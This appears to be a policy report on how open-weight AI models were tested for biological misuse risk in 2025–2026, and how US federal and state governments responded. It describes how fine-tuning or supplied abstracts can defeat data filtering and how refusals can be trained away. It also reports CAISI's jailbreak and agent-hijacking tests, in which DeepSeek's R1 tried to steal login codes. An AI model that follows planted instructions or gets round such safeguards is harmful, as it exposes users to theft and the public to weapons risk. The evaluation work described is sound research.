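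The two results are therefore compatible, and together they suggest that OpenAI's estimate was somewhat too low. If OpenAI's filter worked as well as the one in *Deep Ignorance*, an attacker would need a lot more training to restore the missing knowledge. But the attacks in that experiment took only about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, while OpenAI had assumed an attacker who could spend millions of dollars. With that budget and a good collection of papers, an attacker could train the model far more than O'Brien and colleagues did.

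An attacker could also skip the training and let the model look up the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that were easy to answer with the right paper's abstract and hard without it. Their filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding another safeguard prevented this, but combining the abstract with fine-tuning defeated every defense they tested. OpenAI had given its tuned gpt-oss a web browser, so its scores already reflect the model's ability to look up some of the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that the model may not be adding much when a person can find the dangerous passage with the same search tool.

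Filtering works less well for specialized biological models. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) describes how an attacker may recover harmful abilities from such models after filtering, by fine-tuning them or by reading information out of their internal activity. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* cites Evo 2 as an open model whose developers rely on filtering. A language model such as gpt-oss could help someone operate a specialized biological model, but OpenAI's published test did not examine that combination.

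### Open models in biology by late 2026

No one appears to have repeated OpenAI's worst-case biology test on a leading open model of late 2026, or published such a model's scores on the four main tests OpenAI used for gpt-oss. Outsiders would find the comparison difficult because OpenAI keeps most of the questions in those tests private.

Public testing of newer open models has concentrated on cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers one of the strongest open models of the year, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July. That month UK AISI also published a comparison of how far open models trail closed ones, which measured only cyber abilities. Agarwal's *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (2026) did include knowledge that people could misuse, among several other subjects. He tested the model with its reasoning on and the provider's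 filter active, and again with both off. He did not test it with the reasoning on and the filter off, which is the combination an attacker would want.

Tests of closed models provide some indirect evidence. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on newer editions of the four question sets it had used for gpt-oss. The model beat every human expert who had taken the test on three of the sets, and all but one on the fourth, where the remaining expert had answered only two questions. GPT-5.5 scored 52% on the full Virology Capabilities Test, up from 43.8% for o3 a year earlier. Expert virologists average 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

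*Five Things (June 5, 2026)* reports Epoch AI's estimate that since January the best open models had trailed the best closed models in general ability by about four months. The real gap is probably larger, because companies hold back some of their strongest closed models. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues had put the lag at six to twelve months. Even with a one-year lag, open models would have caught up by mid-2026 with ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI had treated as High in July 2025. By late 2026 the best open models should be well past o3 and may be close to GPT-5.5.

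This estimate assumes that models' ability in biology keeps pace with their general ability, which it might not if open-weight developers filter their training text thoroughly. These developers do not seem to rely much on refusals. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tested 52 models on prompts that its researchers thought a model should refuse to answer for the general public. The most cautious closed models refused nearly all of them, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. Even when an open-weight model does refuse, a user can train the refusals away.

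The most direct evidence about people using a new open model comes from a small trial described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) by Reflection, an American developer. Novices planned how to reconstruct a virus that could be used as a weapon, with help from either an early version of Reflection's Beam model or Kimi K3. Reviewers checked each plan for 14 elements it would need to work in a laboratory. Nobody carried out the plans, and the trial covered only one virus. Reflection acknowledges that the results are not statistically significant. Because the trial compared Beam with Kimi K3, it could show at most whether Beam was more helpful than another open model, not whether either had reached a threshold like OpenAI's High. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for its more capable models.

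## How other US developers tested their 2025 open releases

OpenAI appears to have been the only US company to publish a worst-case biological test of an open-weight model in 2025. Google and Meta also checked whether their open models could help people make weapons, but tested less thoroughly or disclosed much less. Nvidia and Ai2 don't seem to have published a dedicated biological test of the models compared here.

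| Release (2025) | Biological testing | Version tested | Who tested it | Published results | Basis for release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemma 3 (March) | Multiple-choice questions about weapons-related knowledge | Finished chat models | Google | Knowledge "low"; no scores | Benefits must significantly outweigh risks; stronger open models already existed |
| Meta's Llama 4 (April) | Expert-designed tests of help with attacks, plus red-teaming | Not specified | Meta and unnamed experts | None | Meta's framework rules out releasing high-risk models |
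| Nvidia's Llama Nemotron (March and April) | No dedicated test published | None | None | None | Users should check that the model suits their purpose |
| Ai2's Olmo 2 32B (March) | General safety tests only | Finished chat model | Ai2 | A combined safety score | No danger threshold published |

### Google's short test of Gemma 3

Google released Gemma 3 on March 12 in four sizes, the largest with 27 billion weights. The company usually considers the most detailed tests unnecessary for a model if it has thoroughly tested a stronger one. *Introducing Gemma 3* (Farabet and Warkentin, 2025) says that Google made a partial exception for Gemma 3. Because the model had improved at science and mathematics, Google checked whether it could help people create harmful substances.

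Google tested its Gemma 3 models with its own multiple-choice questions on biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and with a separate set on chemical hazards. It concluded in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) that the models had little knowledge of these subjects. It did not publish the models' scores, the scores of human experts, or the score it would have considered concerning.

Low scores on a test of this kind can be reassuring, because a model that lacks basic facts is unlikely to be a good teacher. The test is a much weaker measure of whether a model can find the mistake in a failed laboratory procedure, the skill that mattered most in OpenAI's decision on gpt-oss. Google also tested the finished models and did not report trying to make them more dangerous, though it had good reason to expect that other people would alter them. Farabet and Warkentin mention that users had already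 created more than 60,000 variants of Gemma models.

Google's shortcut resembles OpenAI's later comparison of gpt-oss with o3. The shortcut is sensible if the stronger model is tested without safeguards and the weaker one isn't unusually good at biology. For an open-weight model, Google would also have to consider whether fine-tuning could bring the weaker model up to the stronger one's level.

Google's main argument for releasing Gemma 3 was that its marginal risk was low. It wrote that the model would have "a negligible effect on the overall risk landscape" because larger, powerful open models were already available. This was plausible, since R1 had come out two months earlier. But Google did not compare the models' biological abilities, and size is a poor substitute for such a comparison. When they announced Gemma 3, Farabet and Warkentin reported that it had beaten the much larger Llama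 3 405B and DeepSeek-V3 in early ratings by human users.

Google promised to share open models only when it was confident that the benefits "significantly outweigh the foreseeable risks". Its broader policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, which it had updated in February, defines critical capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. One level covers substantial help with weapons that could kill many people. If a model reaches such a level, Google must protect the model's weights more closely, because anyone who obtains them could remove the safeguards.

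The framework therefore implies that Google should not publish the weights of a model at that level, since publishing them would defeat the purpose of protecting them from theft. In the Gemma 3 report, Google mentioned its commitments under the framework but did not state this implication or report how far Gemma 3 was from the level for weapons.

### Meta's rule and its silence about Llama 4

Meta set a more explicit rule in its Frontier AI Framework, published in February, which divided models into three levels of risk (Meta, 2025). Meta would release a moderate-risk model, one that gave no significant uplift toward any of the attacks the company had mapped out. It would release a high-risk model, which did give significant uplift, only after reducing the risk to moderate. If a model was the deciding factor that made an attack possible, Meta would classify it as critical and stop developing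 it until it found adequate protections.

Meta published this limiting principle more than five months before the White House released a plan that lacked one. It also covers more kinds of attacker than OpenAI's High threshold. It includes small groups with little skill seeking to make known biological or chemical weapons, as well as experts trying to produce more harmful agents or develop new ones.

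The rule is hard to apply. Meta wrote that the science of evaluation was too weak to define significant uplift numerically, so senior managers would decide after consulting experts. METR (2025) compared several companies' safety policies in March and noted a wider lack of consensus on how to determine an acceptable level of risk.

Meta also measured uplift against a baseline that included existing AI models. If R1 already gave an attacker substantial help, a Llama model that gave the same help would provide no uplift and could qualify for release. The threshold would rise whenever another company released a more dangerous model. OpenAI avoided this problem by defining High against a fixed baseline of the tools available in 2021.

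Meta released Llama 4 on April 5 in two sizes, Scout and Maverick, with 109 billion and 400 billion weights. The model card, *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E* (2025), describes tests of whether Llama 4 could meaningfully help malicious people plan or carry out chemical and biological attacks, but Meta did not publish an answer. For cyberattacks, by contrast, it concluded that Llama 4 did not create a plausible risk of catastrophe.

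Meta's release of Llama 4 suggests that the company considered the biological risk moderate at most, but the model card contains no risk rating. The card also doesn't make clear which version Meta tested for its ability to help with weapons. For common uses, Meta tested the models together with Llama Guard 3, a separate filter that an attacker could choose not to run.

Two outside reviews found that Meta had disclosed little about its risk testing. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, compared AI developers in July 2025. It classed Meta's account of its weapons testing as minimal and found no quantitative results. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, part of a university project that scores companies on disclosure, gave Meta credit for identifying risks and publishing thresholds, but not for reporting the results of risk tests or naming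 any outside organization that had tested Llama 4 before release.

The Llama 4 license lets Meta end the rights of a user who breaks its terms, and that user must then delete the model. This might influence a company that wants to avoid a lawsuit. It would do little to stop someone planning an attack in secret, because Meta would first have to identify them.

### Zuckerberg's statement

On July 30, a week after the White House published the Action Plan, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested in a letter titled *Personal Superintelligence* that the company might release less. He wrote that AI far more capable than people was "now in sight" and that Meta wanted everyone to benefit from it. But he expected new safety problems and thought Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

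Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, interpreted Zuckerberg's statement as a possible retreat from open release. It added little to Meta's written policy, because the company had already promised in February to withhold high-risk models. Zuckerberg did not mention biological weapons or specify what would make a model too dangerous to publish. A company may also have commercial reasons to keep its best model closed, and outsiders could not distinguish those reasons from safety concerns based on his statement.

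Meta kept releasing open models. In August 2026 it released a family of small models called Muse Glimmer, along with an essay in which Zuckerberg urged Washington to support American open-source AI against Chinese competition, Fortune (2026) reported. In October it published the weights of a much larger model, Muse Spark Open (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). It kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed, according to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026).

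### Nvidia and Ai2

Nvidia created its first Llama Nemotron models by modifying Meta's Llama models and training them further, especially in reasoning. The new models were much better at difficult science questions than the originals. Meta's earlier safety tests could not measure what Nvidia's training had added, so there was good reason to test again.

Nvidia does not seem to have published a biological evaluation of these models. In its model cards, the company describes trustworthy AI as a shared responsibility and asks developers to make sure a model suits their industry and use. This advice is reasonable for legitimate developers, but it doesn't address users who want to do harm.

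Ai2 released the weights, training data and code for Olmo 2 32B in March. It tested the finished chat model on general safety benchmarks, which mainly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests and still answers harmless ones. One of them, HarmBench, includes some requests about chemical and biological weapons. Ai2 combined the results into a single safety score.

A refusal score shows little about what an attacker could do with an open model. Ai2 partly makes up for this by releasing its training data, which lets outside researchers search it for hazardous biology and study how removing that material affects the model. They cannot do this with Llama 4 or Gemma 3. A nonprofit's 32-billion-parameter model was also unlikely to be the most useful one available to an attacker.

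### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

Evo 2 works with DNA instead of ordinary language, so it needs a safeguard other than teaching the model to decline dangerous questions. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organization in California, developed it with Nvidia and several universities and released it in February 2025. They trained it to predict the next letter in DNA from organisms across the tree of life. Researchers can use it to estimate whether a mutation is likely to be harmful or to propose new DNA sequences.

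Evo 2's developers left out of its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, other animals and plants. They wanted to make the model less useful for studying or designing viruses that could cause disease in people, livestock or crops. They kept the genomes of viruses that infect only bacteria. When they tested the finished model on the excluded viruses, it performed poorly, as they had intended.

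Because Arc left the viral data out of training, it did not have to decide how much uplift was too much or predict which users were dangerous. It also published the training data, so other people can check what was excluded. But the exclusion makes Evo 2 less helpful to scientists developing vaccines and antiviral drugs, who need to understand the same viruses.

Later research suggests that the exclusion makes misuse harder, but its effect may not last because further training can restore some of the missing abilities. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* also found that a model may have learned some relevant patterns indirectly from the data that remained. Arc published the code and weights, which makes legitimate research easier but also helps anyone who wants to continue the training.

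Much of the research measured how well models predict the properties of biological sequences, which is far from producing a working virus. The findings therefore do not mean that a user can easily adapt Evo 2 to design weapons. A user would still need specialist knowledge to judge the model's suggestions and a laboratory to test them, so trained scientists are the most likely to benefit.

### Worst-case tuning after gpt-oss

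Worst-case tuning was still rare in 2025. Google, Meta, Nvidia and Ai2 released the models compared here before OpenAI published its method in August, but they could have followed the U.S. AI Safety Institute's January draft, which recommended fine-tuning a model to bring out its dangerous abilities.

Skipping the test probably did little harm with Gemma 3 and Llama 4. OpenAI judged that gpt-oss, a later model with strong reasoning abilities, fell short of the company's High capability threshold even after tuning, so the two earlier models probably would have too. The larger drawback was that Google and Meta gained no experience with the test before they needed it for more capable models.

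Meta later added worst-case tuning to its policy in the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version of its framework. It promised to train a model in specific dangerous subjects before publishing the weights, to estimate the most the model could do. It also promised to give models suitable tools when testing them as agents. Meta may use versions that do not refuse requests, and may examine how an attacker could split a task among several models, which OpenAI had declined to do for gpt-oss.

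Meta also changed its baseline to what people can already do with existing tools, excluding general-purpose AI, so another company's dangerous release no longer makes Meta's model look safer by this measure. A high-risk model can qualify for release only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. For open weights, Meta tests those safeguards against people who can retrain the model, and few safeguards available in 2026 would be likely to pass.

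Meta has also improved its reporting. The model card for *Muse Glimmer 30B*, one of its August 2026 releases, rates chemical and biological risk as "moderate or lower". Meta gave no such rating for Llama 4. By late 2026, two large American developers had adopted some form of worst-case tuning, too few to call it standard practice.

Federal policy did not require any of this testing. The closest it came was voluntary advice in the AI Safety Institute's unfinished draft. OpenAI and Meta adopted worst-case tuning as company policy, and either can drop it.

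## August to December 2025: how the federal government treated the releases

Federal officials welcomed gpt-oss as a success for American technology but do not seem to have commented publicly on the biological test OpenAI ran before releasing it. Over the next few months, CAISI published evaluations of Chinese open models and used gpt-oss as one of the American models for comparison. Its announcements of those evaluations contained no results on biological weapons.

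### Official reactions to gpt-oss

Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, responded on social media on the day of the release. He wrote that policymakers had been debating a ban on open-weight models a year earlier and that the Trump administration had "changed course", according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). He wanted America to have the best open models, both for innovators to build on and for export. Export Compliance Daily took this to mean that he opposed export controls on open weights.

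Kratsios exaggerated the change. Officials had considered restrictions under Biden, but NTIA had advised against them almost exactly a year before gpt-oss came out, and Biden's export rule had exempted public weights. The main difference was that NTIA wanted to keep the option of restricting open models if the evidence of danger grew, while Kratsios mentioned restrictions only as an idea the administration had abandoned.

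David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, argued in a post on August 9 that "Doomer narratives were wrong", because several strong companies were competing and none had gained control of the technology. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) quotes the post at length. He expected open models to provide 80 to 90% of the capability of the best models at 10 to 20% of the cost. He wanted more American companies to compete in open source "as OpenAI just did", and thought Meta deserved credit too. In April he had written that Llama 4 put the United States "back in the lead" in open source, according to CryptoSlate's *David Sacks says Meta’s open-source Llama 4 puts U.S. in the lead*.

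Sacks was mainly answering the fear that one company or government would control a uniquely powerful AI. Open models reduce that danger, but they make biological misuse harder to prevent. His rough estimate of 80 to 90% was about commercial usefulness, and he did not apply it to biology. Even if it held there, it would not be especially reassuring, because OpenAI was already treating its best closed models as High capability in biology, and a somewhat weaker model could still be dangerous.

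Neither man mentioned biological risk in the passages that Export Compliance Daily and Axios quoted. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, and CAISI itself do not appear to have commented on the test.

On August 5, OpenAI published the model card, which describes the test, and a separate essay for a policy audience, *Open weights and AI for all* (2025), which does not mention biological weapons or malicious fine-tuning. This made it easy to discuss the release without discussing the test. In the essay, the company praised the Action Plan, called AI models "a form of soft power" and promised to offer gpt-oss to foreign governments. It hoped the models would persuade "swing states" to build on American technology. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, also pointed to the Action Plan when he called the release "critically important", according to Axios' *OpenAI's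 new models reshape the race with China* (2025).

The officials had some reason to say nothing about the test, since OpenAI had concluded that gpt-oss was below its danger threshold. But the company had just done voluntarily much of what the U.S. AI Safety Institute recommended in January. Public approval from Kratsios or CAISI would have taken little effort and might have encouraged other developers to do the same.

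In September, Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, told an audience that the AI race came down to market share and dismissed fears of unchecked AI development, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025). The next day he described the administration's goal as having most of the world use American chips, models and applications, according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). By that measure, a company that withholds a model for safety reasons gives up market share to its competitors.

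### Whether CAISI tested gpt-oss before release

There is no public evidence that CAISI tested gpt-oss before OpenAI published the weights. OpenAI names its outside reviewers in the model card, and none of them is a government agency.

CAISI may have tested gpt-oss privately. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (September 12, 2025), OpenAI wrote that it had worked with CAISI for more than a year to evaluate its models, including their chemical and biological capabilities. It described work on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 but did not mention gpt-oss. This would have been a natural place to report any CAISI testing of gpt-oss, though OpenAI was giving examples and not a complete list.

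The two governments did extensive work on OpenAI's closed products. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, and after the launch it found two security flaws that could let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites. CAISI's attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

Britain's AISI began trying to defeat OpenAI's biological safeguards in May. OpenAI gave it unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some protections removed, and access to the reasoning of the models that monitored users. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Toward the end, AISI could still find general ways around the safeguards, but only with sophisticated techniques that set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker developing such a method.

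None of these repairs and safeguards would have helped with downloaded copies of gpt-oss. It was still reasonable for both governments to prioritize ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI considered more dangerous in biology.

CAISI was well placed to check OpenAI's biological test of gpt-oss. According to NIST, the center works with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies to design and conduct evaluations. Government weapons specialists could have judged whether OpenAI's harmless questions were good substitutes for dangerous work, perhaps using information that OpenAI did not have.

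### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI published its first major evaluation of Chinese models on September 30. It compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. It used 19 public and private benchmarks and found that the Chinese models lagged in performance, cost and security, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

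The largest differences were in security. CAISI tried a common jailbreak, wording that tricks a model into answering a request. DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions where an AI agent will read them. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents running on leading American models. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) adds that R1 tried to steal login codes in 37% of these tests, compared with 4% for the American models.

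CAISI also measured how often the models repeated misleading claims favored by the Chinese Communist Party. Ticong reports that V3.1 did so in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines, so the results reflect the models and not the filters on DeepSeek's service. Lutnick concluded that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

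These results are more useful to a business deciding whether to build a product on DeepSeek than to someone judging the risk of biological misuse of an open model. The difference between 94% and 8% disappears once someone trains away the models' refusals, and NIST reported no result on biological weapons.

OpenAI had already published more on biological misuse risk than CAISI did, when it compared gpt-oss with R1-0528. CAISI might have kept biological results confidential, and would have had good reason to, because an official ranking of open models by weapons knowledge could help an attacker choose one.

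Some of the published scores drew criticism. Lambert and Brand (2025), in *Latest open artifacts (#15)*, found that CAISI's scores for DeepSeek were close to the company's own on general knowledge and science, but far from accepted results on a major software engineering test. Hansen (2025) pointed out that CAISI had left out xAI's Grok, an American model known for producing misinformation and hateful language. Including it might have worsened the American results on misleading answers.

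### Kimi K2 Thinking

In November, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot had released that month. CAISI published the results on December 12 in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, along with scores for the earlier models. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved.

| Subject | Benchmark | GPT-5 (closed) | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
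|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CVE-Bench | 65.6 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cyber | Cybench | 73.5 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 63.0 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| General knowledge | MMLU-Pro | 89.8 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| Knowledge in several languages | MMMLU | 87.7 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
| Difficult science questions | GPQA | 86.9 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 91.8 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
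| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 91.9 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

Lutnick's claim of dominance depended on closed models. The administration wanted American open models to lead the world, but its own evaluator found the best Chinese ones ahead of gpt-oss in most subjects. DeepSeek V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks, all except the two on cyberattacks, and Kimi K2 Thinking beat it on seven. NIST also reported that Kimi had advanced what open-weight models could do.

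GPQA is the closest of these benchmarks to biology, because it includes questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The Chinese models' lead on it is weak support for OpenAI's argument that gpt-oss added little to what people could already download, because GPQA does not test laboratory troubleshooting. The scores also depend heavily on how a tester runs the model. OpenAI had reported 80.1% on GPQA for the larger gpt-oss model at its highest reasoning setting, about nine points more than CAISI found for gpt-oss.

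CAISI measured censorship again and found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. It also found that a month after release, Kimi had less than 5% as many downloads as gpt-oss had at the same age, and 10% as many as R1.

Gpt-oss was spreading quickly, as the administration wanted. DeepSeek's models also remained popular. Ticong reported that V3.1 received 97.5 million requests in four weeks through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models. That was about 25% more than the American open-weight model in CAISI's comparison, presumably gpt-oss, received in its first month.

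### Different scrutiny for Chinese and American models

CAISI treated a model differently depending on where it came from and whether its weights were public. It published evaluations of Chinese open models that concentrated on security, censorship and general ability. It tested OpenAI's closed models confidentially, covering chemical and biological capabilities, and OpenAI could fix the problems the testers found. The published evaluations included American open models mainly for comparison with the Chinese ones.

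The Action Plan partly explains this pattern, because the White House had asked CAISI to evaluate American frontier models in partnership with their developers. The results of such partnerships usually stay private, so CAISI probably did more work on American models than the public record shows.

An evaluation of biological capability would have been useful for both Chinese and American open models. CAISI could have downloaded the Chinese models that OpenAI had lacked the capacity to tune, tuned them in the same way as gpt-oss, and told policymakers how dangerous the existing open models were. Without that comparison, a marginal-risk argument depends on claims made by the company that wants to release the model.

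### Trump's proposal at the United Nations

On September 23, a week before CAISI published its DeepSeek evaluation, Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using "an AI verification system that everyone can trust" (quoted in Fluegel, 2025, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*). He blamed the coronavirus pandemic on reckless experiments and called on every nation to help end the development of biological weapons "once and for all", The Washington Times (2025) reported.

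The convention bans countries from developing, producing, acquiring, transferring or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspection system to check whether governments comply. An AI verification system might search trade records, scientific papers or satellite images for signs of a hidden program, although Trump did not explain how his would work. Planning had apparently only begun, since he was still going to meet other leaders about the system, according to NewsNation's *Trump announces AI project to enforce bioweapons rules* (2025).

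Trump's proposal surprised specialists because the United States had opposed verification for more than two decades. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), an article on a disarmament website, notes that Trump spent less than two minutes on the subject and offered little substance. Fluegel was more hopeful and advised countries to stop analyzing the details and use the political opening. The two views are compatible, since even a vague proposal can make negotiations easier if it comes from the country that used to block them.

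The proposal did little about the danger from open models. The convention is an agreement among governments, and verification would target state weapons programs. An attacker who fine-tunes an open model may be one person or a small group, using ordinary equipment and leaving few of the signs of a state program. Trump briefly acknowledged that AI could be dangerous but presented it mainly as a tool for enforcing the ban. He did not discuss models that could help people make weapons or the publication of their weights.

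In the same month, Trump described biological weapons as a threat to the world and Krishnan described the AI race as a contest for market share. Neither man addressed the possibility that a popular American open model could be capable enough to help with a biological attack, which would bring those concerns into conflict.

### Progress on the Action Plan's open-model tasks

The administration made the most visible progress on research computing. On August 14, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and Nvidia announced $152 million for Ai2 to build fully open models for science, with $75 million to come from NSF and $77 million from Nvidia. This was close to what Nathan Lambert and Ai2 had asked for. NSF also invited proposals for a center to operate the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) after its pilot, as the Action Plan had recommended. Choosing an operator and opening the permanent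 service would take longer.

It is less clear how far officials had got by December with the other tasks, which included improving the market for computing power, writing a new national research plan and having NTIA promote open models among small and medium-sized businesses. NTIA's task would have been the easiest to begin because it required meetings rather than new money. It was also the least relevant to biological risk, since small businesses are more likely to need help choosing a model than to need protection from models.

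### Congress and the states

Some members of Congress wanted much stricter rules. In January, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a bill to ban exports of American AI technology to China, which could have made it illegal to publish weights that people in China could download. In September he and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would have required developers to put their most advanced models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations, through an Energy Department testing program before releasing them. Developers that refused would have faced fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill made no general exception for open weights. Neither bill became law in 2025.

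California's governor signed SB 53 on September 29, the day before CAISI published its DeepSeek results. The law took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, whether the weights are open or closed. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model helps someone make biological weapons. They must also report on their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The law does not forbid the release of any model, but the state can penalize a large company that promises in its plan to withhold dangerous weights and then releases them. The company can change its plan if it publishes the change and its reasons.

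New York's legislature went further in June, when it passed the RAISE Act. That version would have prohibited large developers from releasing a frontier model, open or closed, if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a biological attack that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people. Courts or regulators would have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December on the condition that lawmakers amend it, and the agreed changes removed the ban and made the law much more like California's.

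On December 11, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The administration was trying to limit the states' power over AI developers, but it had not published a federal rule on dangerous open weights.

### Whether the government had an unpublished rule

No federal agency appears to have published a limiting principle for open weights by the end of 2025, but an unpublished one may have existed. CAISI's agreements with companies were largely private, and it worked with intelligence agencies. Its staff may have privately agreed on a test result that would lead them to ask a developer to delay a release, much as OpenAI had unpublished thresholds.

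Later events make it less likely that the federal government had a settled rule for open-weight models in 2025. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, a closed model, to partners that the government had approved. It was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Officials were still building a framework for testing new models, which ended up excluding open-weight models, as Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports. If they had agreed on a rule for open weights in 2025, they would probably have started from it.

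The release of gpt-oss does not show whether officials had a secret rule. OpenAI had judged the model to be below High, so officials would probably have let the release go ahead with or without one. A secret rule would also have been of limited use. Developers could not have followed it on their own, so CAISI would have had to test each important open model before its developer published the weights, and there is no sign that it did this for gpt-oss.

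## 2026: open models left out of federal prerelease review

In 2026 the Trump administration created a voluntary process for reviewing powerful AI models before release, but according to press reports it left out open-weight models. Officials designed the process around cyberattacks, and the executive order behind it does not mention biology. That June, the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's closed models, and the company took them offline for everyone. This showed that the administration was willing to intervene when it thought a model was dangerous, but it announced no way to intervene with open models.

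### What Executive Order 14409 covers

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. The order begins with a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" and then acknowledges that advanced AI raises new national security concerns. Most of it is about defending computers. It tells agencies to protect their own systems and asks the Treasury Department to form a clearinghouse where government and industry can coordinate finding and fixing software flaws.

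The order's third section covers unreleased models. Trump gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified measure of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects sensitive government systems, decides which models qualify. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through NIST, and the order does not mention CAISI.

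The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A company could ask whether a model it was building would qualify and, if so, give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The company and the government would then choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early, mainly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The 30 days would come before the release to those partners, so the public might wait longer than that.

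Trump added that nothing in this section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause covers publication as well as development and distribution, so an agency could not use the section to require a company to get approval before posting weights online.

The order is much narrower than Executive Order 14110, which Trump had revoked on his first day in office.

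| | Biden's order (2023) | Trump's order (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities that count | Help with CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Cyber capabilities |
| How a model qualifies | It fits a published definition | The NSA director finds that it has crossed a classified threshold |
| Models that become dangerous after easy modification | Included | Not mentioned |
| What the developer has to do | Report its training plans, security measures and test results | Nothing, though it can offer access for up to 30 days |
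| Power to stop a release | None | None |

Because the threshold depends on cyber capabilities, a model could be excellent at helping people make pathogens and still not qualify. This may matter little for the strongest general-purpose models, which tend to improve at many subjects together. If one qualified because of its hacking ability, the order would not forbid government specialists from using the 30 days to test its biological capabilities too. But a specialized biological model such as Evo 2 would never qualify, because it cannot hack.

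The order also contains no exemption for open weights. As written, it would cover any model with strong enough cyber capabilities, and the process would suit open-weight developers. A company could let the government test its model, share it with trusted partners, and publish the weights only if neither found a serious problem. Early review is more useful for open models than for closed ones, because developers cannot fix or withdraw open models after release. The exemption came two months after the order, in a document that the White House did not publish.

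### Commerce restricts two closed models

Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about Mythos and Fable, its most advanced models. Anthropic would need a license to export or transfer either model, or to give any foreign person access, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The rule applied to foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for all customers.

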